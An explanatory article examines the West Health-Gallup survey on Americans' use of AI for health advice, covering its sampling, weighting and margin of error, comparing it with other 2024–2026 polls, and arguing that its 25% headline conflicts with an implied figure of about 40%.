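# The West Health-Gallup survey on Americans' use of AI for health advice

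## What the survey found and how it was carried out

In April 2026 the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, a joint project of a polling company and a group of health nonprofits, published a survey of US adults. It found that 25% said they had used an AI tool or chatbot for information or advice about physical or mental health. That is over 66 million people, according to the press release, West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026). Gallup asked further questions of respondents who reported such use in the past 30 days. Of these recent users, 59% said they wanted to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% said they wanted to do so afterward. A smaller share, which the release projects to roughly 14 million adults, said AI advice had kept them from a visit they would otherwise have made.

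### Who made the survey

Gallup has polled Americans for about 90 years. West Health is a family of nonprofit organizations in San Diego and Washington, funded solely by the philanthropists Gary and Mary West. It works to lower healthcare costs, chiefly so that older people can keep living independently. Gallup and West Health became partners in 2018 and have run surveys together since 2019, according to West Health-Gallup's *Methodology*. They launched their joint center in November 2025, according to West Health's *Elevating America's Healthcare Experience* (2025). Respondents were still filling in this survey's questionnaire at the time.

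Gallup researchers Stephen Raynes and Ellyn Maese wrote the company's account of the results, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*. They report that about 70% of adults had used an AI tool for some purpose and 25% had used one for a health question, so a little over a third of AI users had done so.

The AI questions were part of a wider survey about healthcare. West Health's *Americans' Ability to Afford Healthcare Falls to Five-Year Low* (June 2026) draws on the same 5,660 respondents and reports that only 49% of adults could consistently afford care and medicines. The same people therefore answered questions about both chatbots and medical bills, and one set of questions can affect answers to the other. In the first half of 2021, Gallup put its affordability questions inside a much larger questionnaire on COVID-19, and the center's methodology page acknowledges that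 the pandemic questions measurably shifted the answers. Neither 2026 release gives the order of the questions, so the size of any such effect here is unknown.

### From the panel to 5,660 respondents

Gallup drew its respondents from the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 people that it began recruiting in 2004. It recruits members by calling random landline and cellphone numbers and writing to random addresses, and only people it invites can join. This makes the panel probability-based. Many online polls instead use opt-in panels, which recruit through advertisements or customer lists and often let people sign themselves up. Gallup points out that pollsters do not know how likely any given person was to end up in an opt-in panel, and they need that probability to calculate sampling error.

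Although Gallup invites people at random, those who accept are not a random sample. Gallup (2022) reports that about 10% of the people it approaches typically join the panel, and that about 40% of members typically respond when invited to a 15-minute survey open for a week. In the center's state-by-state survey in the summer of 2025, 51% of the invited panel members took part. Combining the two stages, roughly four or five in every hundred people Gallup originally approached take part in a given survey, before accounting for members who leave the panel in between. The release on AI does not include a response rate.

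A low response rate biases the results only if the people who decline differ from those who answer in ways that matter to the question. For most questions about healthcare, it isn't known whether they do. For questions about AI, there is some reason to suspect it, because people who are happy to fill in web surveys for an average reward of around $5 may also be more comfortable with chatbots than others of the same age and education. If so, the 25% figure is somewhat too high, but there is no way to check this from the survey.

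Respondents with internet access answered on the web, and those without regular access got a printed questionnaire to mail back. Some other panels give their offline members an internet connection instead. Gallup doesn't, because it considers a person with a new connection an internet user who no longer represents people who are offline. This matters much more in a survey about AI than in one about insurance, for example, because people without regular internet access presumably use chatbots very little, and a web-only survey would have left them out.

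Respondents returned the questionnaires between October 27 and December 22, 2025, so a question about "the past 30 days" covers a different period for different people, starting as early as late September. West Health and Gallup published the results on April 15, 2026, when the answers were four to six months old.

The last step is weighting. Each panel member starts with a base weight that corrects for their chance of selection, so people from groups that Gallup sampled lightly count for more. Gallup then usually applies raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population on one characteristic at a time and repeats the process until the sample matches on all of them. Gallup lists gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region as its standard characteristics. The targets come from the Current Population Survey, the federal government's monthly survey of households. Weighting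 is needed partly because some groups are more prone to leave the panel, including adults under 30, Black and Hispanic members, and those with no more than a high-school education. The remaining members of these groups are given more weight to make up for those who left.

Weighting repairs an imbalance in anything on that list. It does nothing directly about enthusiasm for technology, which is not on it.

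### Margin of error and design effect

West Health reports a maximum margin of sampling error of ±2.1 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. This means that if Gallup repeated the survey many times with new samples, about 95 of every 100 results would fall within 2.1 points of the figure it would get by asking everyone. The margin accounts only for chance differences between samples, not for errors caused by misread questions, faulty memories or some people's reluctance to take part.

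For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, the margin depends on the number of respondents alone. It is widest for percentages near 50, where the formula for 5,660 people gives

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,660) ≈ 0.013, or ±1.3 points.

The reported margin of error, 2.1 percentage points, is much wider than the 1.3 points expected from a simple random sample of the same size. The difference comes from weighting and the sample design. *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* (Zipf and Valliant, 2025) defines the design effect as the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under simple random sampling. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the design effect here is (2.1 / 1.3)², or about 2.6. Dividing the 5,660 respondents by 2.6 gives an effective sample size of about 2,200,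 which means the survey has about the same sampling error as a simple random sample of 2,200 people.

Weighting makes a survey less precise because the result depends more on some respondents than on others. If half of 1,000 respondents get a weight of 0.5 and the other half a weight of 1.5, the second half account for three quarters of the result, and a few odd answers among them move it further than they would with equal weights. The usual formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965, sets the design effect at 1 plus the squared ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. In this example the design effect is 1.25, so the 1,000 respondents give only as much precision as 800 equally weighted ones. If unequal weights alone produced the AI survey's design effect of 2.6, their standard deviation must have been larger than their mean, which means that some respondents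 counted many times as much as others.

The earlier surveys in the series had smaller margins of error. West Health-Gallup's *Tracking Healthcare Affordability and Value* (2025) gives ±1.6 points for 6,296 adults who answered in late 2024, which implies a design effect of about 1.7 and an effective sample of about 3,750. Gallup gives ±1.7 points for the 5,149 adults surveyed the previous winter, an effective sample of about 3,300. The 2025 survey was less precise than that winter survey even though it had more respondents. West Health does not explain why, but the likely cause is more uneven weights.

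None of this undermines the headline figure of 25%. The margin of error shrinks as a percentage moves away from 50, and at 25% it is about ±1.8 points. That puts the share of adults between roughly 23% and 27%, or about 62 to 71 million people. The design effect of 2.6 is only a guide, because design effects vary between estimates from the same survey. Zipf and Valliant show that in one federal health survey, the same formula gave a design effect of about 0.7 for average height and 6.8 for average body mass index.

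Results for small groups need more caution. With the same design effect, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about ±8 points among 400 respondents and about ±11 among 200, the smallest number for which the center displays results on its data site. A five-point difference between two income brackets could easily be due to chance.

### Which people a percentage describes

The 25% figure is a share of US adults, but most of the survey's percentages are not. The 59% who research before a visit is a share of recent users, as are nearly all the figures on motives, trust and safety. The same answers can give different percentages depending on which group is used as the total. Among recent users, 59% had asked AI about nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, a page on the center's data site, gives 24%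 for the same topic because its total is everyone who answered the survey.

The same site gives the number of people who answered each question. West Health-Gallup's *Comfort sharing physical health issues with AI tools* records 5,633 answers to a question for all respondents. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* records 2,407 answers to a question for recent users, well over a quarter of the sample. With 2,407 respondents and a design effect of 2.6, the margin of error for percentages near 50 is about ±3.2 points, roughly 1.5 times the margin in the release.

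A smaller discrepancy between the data site and the release probably comes from skipped questions. The site excludes people who skipped a question from its percentages. There, West Health-Gallup's *Reasons for using AI for health-related information (last 30 days)* reports that 62% of recent users did research before a visit, while the release reports 59%. Of the twelve reasons that both list, eleven are one to three points higher on the site and one is the same, so the two sets agree for practical purposes. This pattern would result if the release included people who skipped the question and counted them as not having said yes, but West Health does not say whether it did.

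### What counted as AI

The survey used the broad phrase "AI tool or chatbot". West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)* reproduces the list of tool types shown to recent users, who were asked to select all that applied. Another question, in West Health-Gallup's *AI tools used*, asked all adults which types they had ever used for any purpose.

| Type of tool | Recent users, for health, past 30 days | All adults, ever, any purpose |
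|---|---|---|
| General conversational AI (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) | 61% | 51% |
| AI within a web search (such as Google's AI summary) | 55% | 49% |
| Wearable device with AI insights (Apple Watch, Fitbit, Oura) | 17% | 18% |
| Nutrition or fitness app with AI insights | 8% | 7% |
| Symptom checker with AI insights (Ada, Buoy) | 4% | 3% |
| Mental health chatbot or app (Wysa, Replika) | 2% | 2% |
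| Other | 3% | 3% |
| Don't know | 7% | 5% |
| Never used any | not offered | 25% |

The 70% in Raynes and Maese's report is what remains in the right-hand column after subtracting the 25% who had never used any such tool and the 5% who did not know. The left-hand column adds up to well over 100%, and at least 16% of recent users must have used both a conversational tool and AI in web search. Few recent users used products made for medical questions; 4% used symptom checkers, which ask about complaints and suggest possible causes. People mostly took their health questions to general-purpose tools that they already had or that were built into their search engine.

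The 55% for web search needs the most careful reading because, while people open ChatGPT on purpose, someone who types "swollen knee" into Google may get an AI-written paragraph above the links without asking for one. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, these summaries appear when the company's systems determine that they would be especially helpful, and users cannot turn the feature off, though after searching they can pick a filter that shows plain web links. Some of the survey's AI users may therefore have searched in 2025 the same way they had for years, and used AI only because Google had changed its results.

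The survey can also undercount users. Someone who reads such a summary every week without noticing that software wrote it would answer no to the question about AI and be left out of the 25%. Wearables raise a similar problem, because people may not think of a watch that turns a night's heart rate into a sleep score as AI, or of the score as health advice. Among recent users, 7% could not say what type of tool they had used.

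The 25% figure for people who "used AI for health information" would count someone who glanced at an AI summary above the search results the same as someone who spent an hour discussing a biopsy report with a chatbot. Of the recent users, 39% did not select a conversational tool. A survey that asked only about chatbots would probably have found fewer users.

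## What earlier polls had found, from 2024 to October 2025

Pollsters had been asking Americans about AI and health for more than a year when Gallup began its fieldwork on October 27, 2025. Their estimates of the share who used AI for health ranged from 14% to 52%. Use was growing over that period, but much of the spread comes from whom they asked and how they worded the question.

### KFF's poll of June 2024

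KFF, a nonprofit that researches health policy, surveyed 2,428 adults between June 3 and 24, 2024. Presiado, Montero and colleagues (2024) reported in *KFF Health Misinformation Tracking Poll* that 17% used AI chatbots at least once a month to find health information and advice. The share was 25% among adults under 30, but only 358 people were in that group, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower. Since 64% of all adults said they had used or interacted with AI, a little over a quarter of AI users were asking chatbots about health at least once a month.

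KFF reached about five in six of its respondents through a random sample of home addresses and the rest by dialing random prepaid cellphone numbers. It also weighted the results by how often people use the internet, which Gallup's standard weighting leaves out.

When KFF asked about chatbot information in general, 56% of respondents, including half of AI users, were not confident that they could tell what was true from what was false. About a third of adults were confident that health information from chatbots was accurate, and 29% trusted chatbots to give reliable health information, compared with 54% for practical tasks such as cooking and home maintenance. More than half did not know whether AI was doing more to help or to hurt people looking for accurate health information online.

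Presiado and colleagues warned that their figures for AI use might miss people who used it unknowingly through search engines and social media. An April 2025 survey of more than 1,600 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center gives a rough idea of how many. In that survey, 79% said they were likely to look online for the answer to a question about a symptom or condition, and nearly two-thirds of those, or about half of all adults, had seen AI-generated responses. KFF's health question covered only chatbots, while Gallup later counted these AI-generated responses too.

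### People over 50 in early 2025

The lowest figure of the period was 14%, the share of people aged 50 and older who had ever used AI to get health information. It comes from *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI*, a report from the University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging, which surveyed 2,883 people aged 50 to 97 in February 2025.

The 14% is a share of everyone in that age range, including people who had never used AI. Some 55% had used AI for at least one of six purposes, most often entertainment, and about a quarter of these users had used it for health information. The poll counted voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri as well as chatbots, so the 14% includes anyone who had asked a smart speaker about flu symptoms even once. The share for chatbots alone would presumably have been lower.

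Among people in the National Poll on Healthy Aging who had used AI for health information, 47% said getting it from a human was better, 26% said the two were about the same and 10% said AI was better. The rest were unsure.

### Verasight's test of two wordings

Four months later, the survey company Verasight got a figure more than three times as high. It surveyed 1,000 adults between June 25 and 30, 2025, randomly splitting them into two groups to compare two names for the technology. One group of 490 answered a question about using "an artificial intelligence tool" for health-related information, and Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools* reports that 52% had done so in the past year. The other 510 answered the same question about "a large language model", the technical name for the kind of system behind a chatbot, and *Half of Americans didn't turn to large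 language models for health questions* reports a figure of 49%.

The two results differ by about three points, but the margin of error on the difference is between seven and eight points, so the test shows no clear effect of the wording. This is not very surprising, because both versions gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples, so a respondent who had never heard of a large language model could work out what the question meant.

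Verasight asked half its sample, 490 people, about AI tools. Of these, 52% had used one for health at least once during the year, including 21% of the group who had done so only once or twice. About 32% did so at least monthly, 15% at least weekly and 3% every day. The share a pollster reports as using AI for health therefore depends on how often someone must use it to be counted.

Verasight's sample also differs from those of KFF and Gallup. In a methodology statement for a later survey, Verasight (2026) lists three sources for its panel: random sampling of addresses, random text messages and "dynamic online targeting". Castle, Enns and colleagues describe the last of these in *Novel sampling methodology combining probability sampling with online recruitment*. (Peter Enns works at both Cornell University and Verasight.) The company invites people who are active on social media or search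 sites, choosing them by location, by details such as the age they gave when registering, and by predictions from their online behavior. It adjusts the invitations to fill gaps in the sample. Castle and colleagues class this as nonprobability recruitment. The panel therefore mixes random and nonrandom recruitment, but Verasight's stated margins of about ±5 points are based on a formula meant for random samples.

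People recruited through social media and search engines may well be keener on chatbots than the average adult, and another result from the same survey suggests this. Verasight's *Half of Americans rarely or never use generative AI* reports that 30% of the 1,000 respondents never used applications such as ChatGPT, so 70% did. In Gallup's survey several months later, only 51% of adults had ever used a general conversational AI tool. The questions were not identical, and some of Verasight's respondents may have counted AI summaries in web search, but the 19-point gap is large.

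### Two polls in October 2025

NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,096 adults from its probability-based panel between October 9 and 13, 2025. Burke-Garcia (2025), in *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information*, reported that 27% had used AI at least once to get health information and that another 24% might do so in the future. The margin of error was ±4.1 percentage points. Users tended to be younger, better educated and better off. About one adult in five trusted AI for health information at least as much as their own healthcare provider, including 6% who trusted it more.

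Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, finished a survey of 5,111 adults on October 26, the day before Gallup started. It asked how often people got health information from each of seven sources, including "AI chatbots like ChatGPT or Gemini". In the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026), 2% answered extremely often, 5% often, 15% sometimes, 18% rarely and 59% never. Pew's headline figure of 22% combines the first three answers, and including "rarely" raises it to about 40%.

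Chatbots were the least used of the seven sources. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85% of adults got health information from providers at least sometimes, 60% from major health websites such as WebMD and 36% from social media. Chatbot use fell with age, from 32% of adults under 30 to 10% of those 65 and older. Uninsured people were more likely than insured people to use chatbots, even after Pew accounted for age, income and other factors.

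Pew also asked people to rate the sources they used, and those who used chatbots liked them more for convenience than for accuracy.

| Source | Extremely or very convenient | Extremely or very accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare providers | 49% | 65% |
| Major health websites | 59% | 48% |
| AI chatbots | 48% | 18% |
| Social media | 40% | 7% |

Users rated chatbots about as convenient as providers, but far fewer considered them highly accurate. Most users (58%) called the information somewhat accurate, and 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate. Pew asked only half of its sample about convenience and accuracy, so these ratings come from 1,057 people. In a group of that size, the five-point difference between the 23% and the 18% who called the information highly accurate is close to what chance could produce.

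Anyone who got health information from chatbots, even rarely, could rate it, and nearly half of this group had answered "rarely". Pasquini and colleagues found that 45% of those who used chatbots for health often or extremely often considered the information highly accurate, against 13% of less frequent users. People who trust chatbots may use them more, or regular use may build trust, and a single survey cannot show which explanation is right.

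The October polls by NORC and Pew were not yet public when Gallup's fieldwork began. NORC published its results in November 2025, and Pew published its results on April 7, 2026, eight days before West Health and Gallup released theirs.

### Why the results do not form a trend

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Time frame | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presiado and colleagues, KFF | June 3–24, 2024 | 2,428 adults | At least monthly | AI chatbots, for health information and advice | 17% |
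| National Poll on Healthy Aging | February 4–28, 2025 | 2,883 people aged 50–97 | Ever | AI that people speak or type to, for health information | 14% |
| Verasight, first half | June 25–30, 2025 | 490 adults | Past year | "Artificial intelligence tool", for health-related information | 52% |
| Verasight, second half | June 25–30, 2025 | 510 adults | Past year | "Large language model", for health-related information | 49% |
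| Burke-Garcia, NORC | October 9–13, 2025 | 1,096 adults | Ever | AI, for health information | 27% |
| Pasquini and colleagues, Pew | October 20–26, 2025 | 5,111 adults | None given | AI chatbots, as a source of health information | 22% at least sometimes; 7% often or extremely often; 59% never |

The polls used four different time frames, so their results measure different things and do not form a trend. The figures in the result column more than triple between February and June 2025 and then fall by almost half before October, but actual use of AI for health did not change in that way.

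The share of people who have "ever" used AI for health advice includes someone who asked ChatGPT about a rash in 2023 and never went back, so it can keep rising even while regular use falls. "Past year" excludes that person, but counts someone who tried it once last spring the same as someone who uses it every day. "At least monthly" covers people with something like a habit. "At least sometimes" has no fixed meaning, because respondents decide what counts as "sometimes". Someone with diabetes who consults a chatbot once a month might call that "rarely", while a healthy person who did so twice in a year might say "sometimes".

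The time frames cannot explain all of the differences, though. Everyone who used AI for health in the past year has also used it at some point, so an "ever" figure should be at least as high as a "past year" figure. Yet NORC's "ever" figure in October was more than 20 points below Verasight's "past year" figure in June. Any growth in use between the two polls would make this gap harder to explain, and it is far too wide to be sampling error.

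Verasight's recruitment probably accounts for part of the difference. Scaling its result down in proportion to Gallup's lower count of conversational AI users gives about 37%, which is still ten points above NORC's figure but close to Pew's 40%. Pew and Verasight both asked how often people used AI for health, with "never" at one end of the scale, while NORC reported only whether people had used it. Someone who barely remembers one exchange with a chatbot may choose "rarely" or "once or twice" on a scale, but say no if the only choices are yes and no. This would also help explain why Pew got a higher figure than NORC within two weeks, even though Pew asked only about chatbots and NORC asked about AI in general. None of these polls tested the explanation directly.

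The Michigan result fits the same pattern. In Pew's survey, 38% of people aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and older got health information from chatbots at least rarely, compared with 14% of everyone over 50 in Michigan's poll. Growth in use over the eight months between the polls must account for some of the difference. But Michigan's poll included health information in a list of purposes, and people may pass over an item in a list that they would have remembered if asked how often they did it.

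KFF found that 17% used AI for health advice at least once a month in June 2024, and Verasight found that 29% to 32% did in June 2025. Because the two polls' samples differed, this gap doesn't reliably show that monthly use nearly doubled in a year. KFF repeated its own question in 2026 and found 29% monthly use, which gives a firmer comparison with its 2024 result.

NORC's 27% is the earlier result closest to Gallup's 25%. The difference is well within the polls' margins of error, but the agreement is reassuring only if Gallup's figure, like NORC's, counts everyone who has ever used AI for health.

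## How many people used AI for health: 25% or about 40%

The survey's best-known figure, that one in four adults has used AI for health, does not fit its other results. Three separate calculations from Gallup's and West Health's own numbers put the share of adults who used it in the past 30 days at about 40%, but recent users cannot outnumber people who have ever used it. Neither Gallup's report nor the press release mentions this discrepancy or gives the 40% figure, which is inferred from numbers that the two organizations published separately.

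### What the 25% measures

Raynes and Maese set no time limit on the 25%, saying only that these people "have used" AI for health questions. They compare this figure with the roughly 70% who had used AI for any purpose, based on a question about which tools people had ever used. The 25% is therefore probably the share of adults who had ever asked AI about health. West Health's press release uses almost the same wording and also sets no time limit.

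In the Associated Press article *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, Swenson and Sanders (2026) instead reported the figure as the share of adults who had consulted AI about health within the past 30 days. They may have seen the questionnaire, or they may have carried over the 30-day limit from the follow-up questions, most of which do use it. In a later summary, Gallup wrote only that one in four Americans "use" AI for health information, which doesn't show whether the figure is limited to the past 30 days.

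The exact wording of the question would settle this. The center's data site gives the wording of many of the survey's AI questions, but it does not seem to have a page for this one. The closest is the West Health-Gallup page on health topics. Its title refers to what people "have ever used" AI for, but the question below it begins "In the past 30 days".

### Three calculations that give about 40%

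The first calculation uses the topics page, which gives the share of all respondents who had asked AI about each of seven topics in the past 30 days. For six of those topics, West Health's release gives the share of recent users who had done so. Dividing the first share by the second gives recent users as a share of all respondents. For nutrition or exercise, 24% of respondents and 59% of recent users said yes, so recent users were about 41% of respondents (0.24 / 0.59). The other five topics give nearly the same result.

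| Topic asked about in the past 30 days | All respondents | Recent users | Implied size of the group of recent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition or exercise | 24% | 59% | 41% of adults |
| Physical symptoms | 23% | 58% | 40% |
| Medication side effects | 18% | 46% | 39% |
| Explanation of medical information, such as test results | 18% | 44% | 41% |
| A diagnosis or medical condition | 15% | 38% | 39% |
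| Mental health or emotional concerns | 10% | 24% | 42% |
| Preparing for a doctor's visit | 9% | not given | – |

The small differences in the last column are consistent with rounding. A published 24% could be anything from 23.5% to 24.5%. If we allow for this in every row, a single group of between 39.5% and 40.7% of adults fits all six topics, while a group of 25% fits none of them. If recent users were a quarter of adults, the 59% of them who asked about nutrition or exercise would be 15% of adults, nine points below the figure on the data site.

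The same division works on KFF's 2026 poll. KFF reported that 41% of people who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, and that those who had uploaded it were 13% of all adults. Dividing 13 by 41 gives 32%, which matches the share of adults KFF reported as users.

The second calculation uses the number of people who answered each question. West Health-Gallup's data site records 2,407 answers to the question about forgone visits, which was asked of recent users. That is 42.5% of the 5,660 people in the sample, while a quarter would be 1,415. Another question for recent users, in *Helpfulness of AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, has 2,397 answers. Skipped questions make little difference to these counts, since *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information*, a question for everyone, has 5,630 answers, 30 short of the full sample.

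The third comes from the estimate of forgone visits. Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users did not see a provider because of AI advice, and they project this to 14 million adults. That implies about 100 million recent users. West Health equates 25% of adults with just over 66 million people, which implies about 265 million adults, so 100 million is 38% of adults. If there were 66 million recent users, 14% of them would be about 9 million people.

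Rounding matters more here because both the 14% and the 14 million are rounded. The group could be anywhere from 93 to 107 million people, or 35% to 41% of adults. That range includes 40% and is well above 25%. This result is also the most telling of the three because Gallup made the projection itself, and it must have started from a group much larger than the 66 million in the press release.

### Explanations that do not work

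A difference in time frame doesn't explain the gap between 25% and about 40%. If the 25% covers people's whole lives, it should be larger than the 40% figure, which covers only one month. If the Associated Press is right that the 25% covers the past 30 days, both figures describe the same month.

Different time periods would explain the gap only if the labels were reversed, with 25% having used AI for health in the past month and 40% having ever used it. The title of the topics page suggests they should be. However, the questions on topics, reasons, types of tool, forgone visits and helpfulness all specify the past 30 days. The helpfulness question has four answers, from "very helpful" to "not helpful at all", and none is for people who got no information from AI that month, so it would make little sense to ask someone who last consulted a chatbot more than a month earlier.

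Gallup might instead have shown the topics only to people who had used AI for some purpose, but this fits the other figures poorly. The 24% for nutrition or exercise would then be a share of about 70% of adults, or 17% of all adults, and the division would put recent users at about 29%. That is close to 25%, but 29% of the sample is about 1,600 people, far fewer than the 2,407 who answered the question on forgone visits, and 14% of that group would be about 11 million adults rather than 14 million.

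Weighting is a more serious objection to the second calculation, because the 2,407 is a raw count and AI users can be overrepresented among the people who answer a survey. For weighting to bring 42.5% down to 25%, people outside the group would have to count, on average, 2.2 times as much as people in it. That isn't impossible, given how uneven this survey's weights appear to be. But the first calculation uses percentages that seem to be weighted already. West Health-Gallup's percentages for the two types of tool that recent users chose most often exactly match those in Raynes and Maese's report. Weighting would bring 42.5% down to 40% if people outside the group counted, on average, only about 11% more than those in it.

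Skipped questions could also shift the first calculation slightly. They probably explain why West Health-Gallup's percentages for people's reasons are a little higher than those in the release. If 3% to 5% of recent users left these questions blank, that would be enough to lower 73% to 71% and 62% to 59%.

Questionnaires that ask for a yes or no on every line of a list commonly get that many blanks. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, tested such lists on students at Washington State University. On average, 2.7% of respondents marked only the items that applied to them and ignored the "no" column, and on one question 11.3% did. Gallup's question about types of tool told people to select all that applied, so an unmarked item meant it did not apply. This may be why the site and Gallup's report agree exactly on that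 question.

If people left the topic questions unanswered as often as the questions about reasons, the 24% for nutrition or exercise would be about 23% of the whole sample, and the implied group would shrink to 38% or 39% of adults. The published figures therefore don't support an estimate more precise than "about 40%."

### Why a list of topics finds more users

The most likely explanation is that the two figures come from different questions. Gallup may have asked one general question about using AI for health, which gave 25%, and separately asked everyone about the seven topics, counting anyone who said yes to at least one as a recent user. The published figures all fit this explanation, but no published document confirms it.

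A general question leaves respondents to remember what they asked AI and decide whether it was health information. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a high-protein dinner or a running plan might well answer no. The same person says yes to the topic list because it includes nutrition and exercise, which reminds them of the request and makes clear that it counts.

Pew saw a similar effect in its surveys about the web. In December 2002, it asked 1,220 internet users about 16 specific health topics, such as vaccinations and exercise, and 80% had looked up at least one online. When an earlier survey asked internet users in general terms whether they looked for health information online, 62% said yes, according to *Half of American Adults Have Searched Online for Health Information*, a web page that quotes Pew's report. Pew Research Center's *Internet Health Resources* (2003) reports that 66% said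 yes to the general question in March 2003, so growth in health searches cannot explain the higher December figure. Pew attributed it to the topics working as "reminders" of searches people had forgotten.

The gap between Pew's two questions was 14 points, and Gallup's is about 15, but Gallup's is proportionally larger. Pew counted about 1.2 times as many people with its list as with its general question in March, while Gallup seems to have counted 1.6 times as many, even though its list covered only a month. The effect could plausibly be stronger for AI, because people know when they are searching the web but may barely notice an AI summary at the top of the results. Still, Pew's results explain the direction of Gallup's gap better than its size.

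Experiments on questionnaires support the idea that people report more when they must consider each item separately. Smyth and colleagues compared yes/no lists with "check all that apply" lists in 16 tests. Respondents marked an average of 5.0 items per question on the yes/no lists and 4.1 on the check-all lists. In the web surveys, they also spent about two and a half times as long on the yes/no lists, and the extra clicking didn't seem to explain all of the difference.

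Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, found the same effect among 4,581 US adults. They asked about 12 unpleasant experiences, giving a random half of the sample yes/no questions and the other half a checklist. The yes/no figures were 8 percentage points higher on average. For example, 19% of the yes/no group said a health insurer had denied them coverage, compared with 13% of the checklist group.

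Neither experiment compared a list with a single general question, so they don't show how large the difference should be in Gallup's survey. They would apply more directly if the 25% came from a checklist of purposes, with health as one box among several. Raynes and Maese compare health use with use "for any purpose", which is consistent with a checklist but also with a simple yes/no question. The effect also depends on layout. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* reports almost no difference between a checklist and yes/no items shown together in a grid, but a difference of about three points when the yes/no items appeared as a series. Gallup does not show how it laid out its topics.

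A higher figure may be an overestimate. Some people tend to answer yes regardless of the question, and a list of topics gives them several chances to do so. Suppose that 25% of adults were recent users, and that each of the others had a 2% chance of wrongly saying yes to each topic. If these errors were independent, about 13% of the others would say yes at least once over seven topics, and the survey result would be about 35% instead of 25%. People may also count a conversation from two months ago as one from the past 30 days.

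Lau and Kennedy had good reason to trust their higher figures, because few people would falsely report a bankruptcy or addiction treatment. Their argument is weaker here, because asking a chatbot about food carries no such stigma. Smyth and colleagues tested for careless agreement by adding a "don't know" or "neutral" option to two of their yes/no lists, and this did not reduce the share of "yes" answers. That is somewhat reassuring, but their respondents were students answering questions about campus life.

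Other polls show that asking about a list of health uses can produce a total like Gallup's. If 40% of adults were recent users, the total was 16 points higher than the share who asked about the most common topic, because different people asked about different things. In May 2026, Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* found a 17-point difference. About 44% of adults had used AI for at least one listed health purpose in the past three months, and 27% had used it for the most common one, understanding a condition, symptom or diagnosis. The difference was smaller in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), where 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons and 28% for the most common one.

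### What "one in four" can mean

If the 25% is the share who said yes to a general question about whether they had ever used AI for health, it measures how many people think of themselves as having done so. Closer to two in five adults, or about 105 million, used it in a single month if every topic on the list counts as health. "One in four" would then be a considerable undercount.

On the Associated Press's reading, both figures cover the past 30 days, and the choice between them depends mostly on what counts as health information. Even if diet and exercise tips are excluded, the total is very likely above 25%, because 23% of adults asked about physical symptoms and others asked only about a medicine, a test result, a diagnosis or their mental health. The exact total is unknown because the published figures do not show how far these groups overlap.

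If 40% is the share of Americans who have ever used AI for health, "one in four" would be correct for recent use. The percentages Gallup gives for recent users would then describe a wider group, including people who had not consulted AI for months. The wording of the questions makes this the least likely of the three readings.

Polls from October 2025 suggest that the difference came from the questions. NORC asked whether people had ever used AI for health and got 27%, while Pew asked how often they did and got about 40%. Those polls had different samples, which could explain part of the gap, but Gallup seems to have gotten both 25% and about 40% from the same respondents.

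The larger figure also raises the share of AI users who had asked about health. If 70% of adults had used AI for anything and 40% had used it for health, that share is 57%, rather than the little over a third implied by the 25% figure. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults used chatbots in June 2026 and 34% used them for health, which is two thirds of chatbot users. Pew's survey was later and covered only chatbots, but its result is much closer to 57% than to a third.

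Multiplying the survey's other results by 25% gives the wrong totals. For example, 59% of 66 million would suggest that 39 million adults had asked AI about nutrition or exercise in the past month, but the data site's 24% corresponds to about 64 million. FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* (2026) confused the groups when it attributed the forgone visits to 14% of everyone polled, which would be about 37 million adults. Its next sentence gave Gallup's estimate of 14 million.

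## What people asked, and why they asked before or after seeing a doctor

Recent users asked AI everyday questions more often than questions about a diagnosis. West Health reports that 59% asked about nutrition or exercise, 58% about physical symptoms, 46% about medication side effects, 44% about medical information such as test results or doctor's notes, 38% about a diagnosis or condition, and 24% about mental health.

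Preparing for a doctor's visit was the least common of the seven topics. West Health-Gallup reports it only as a share of all respondents (9%), which is roughly 22% of recent users if recent users were about 40% of adults. Raynes and Maese write that AI has helped users "prepare for appointments with healthcare providers", but the figures they cite are for side effects, medical information and diagnoses.

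Surveys depend on what people remember asking. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Microsoft researchers Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) instead examined more than 500,000 health conversations people had with the company's chatbot in January 2026. They used software to summarize each conversation and sort it by purpose. About 40% sought general information, such as how a treatment works, and nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions. The true share of personal questions may be higher, because someone worried about their own cholesterol may ask only what high cholesterol means.

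Only about 22% of these conversations came from the United States, and one person could have had many of them, so the percentages can't be compared with Gallup's. The study found that one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or an aging parent. Gallup's published questions don't cover this, but some of its recent users were presumably asking for other people too, and the doctor they had in mind may have been their child's pediatrician.

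### Speed, curiosity and research

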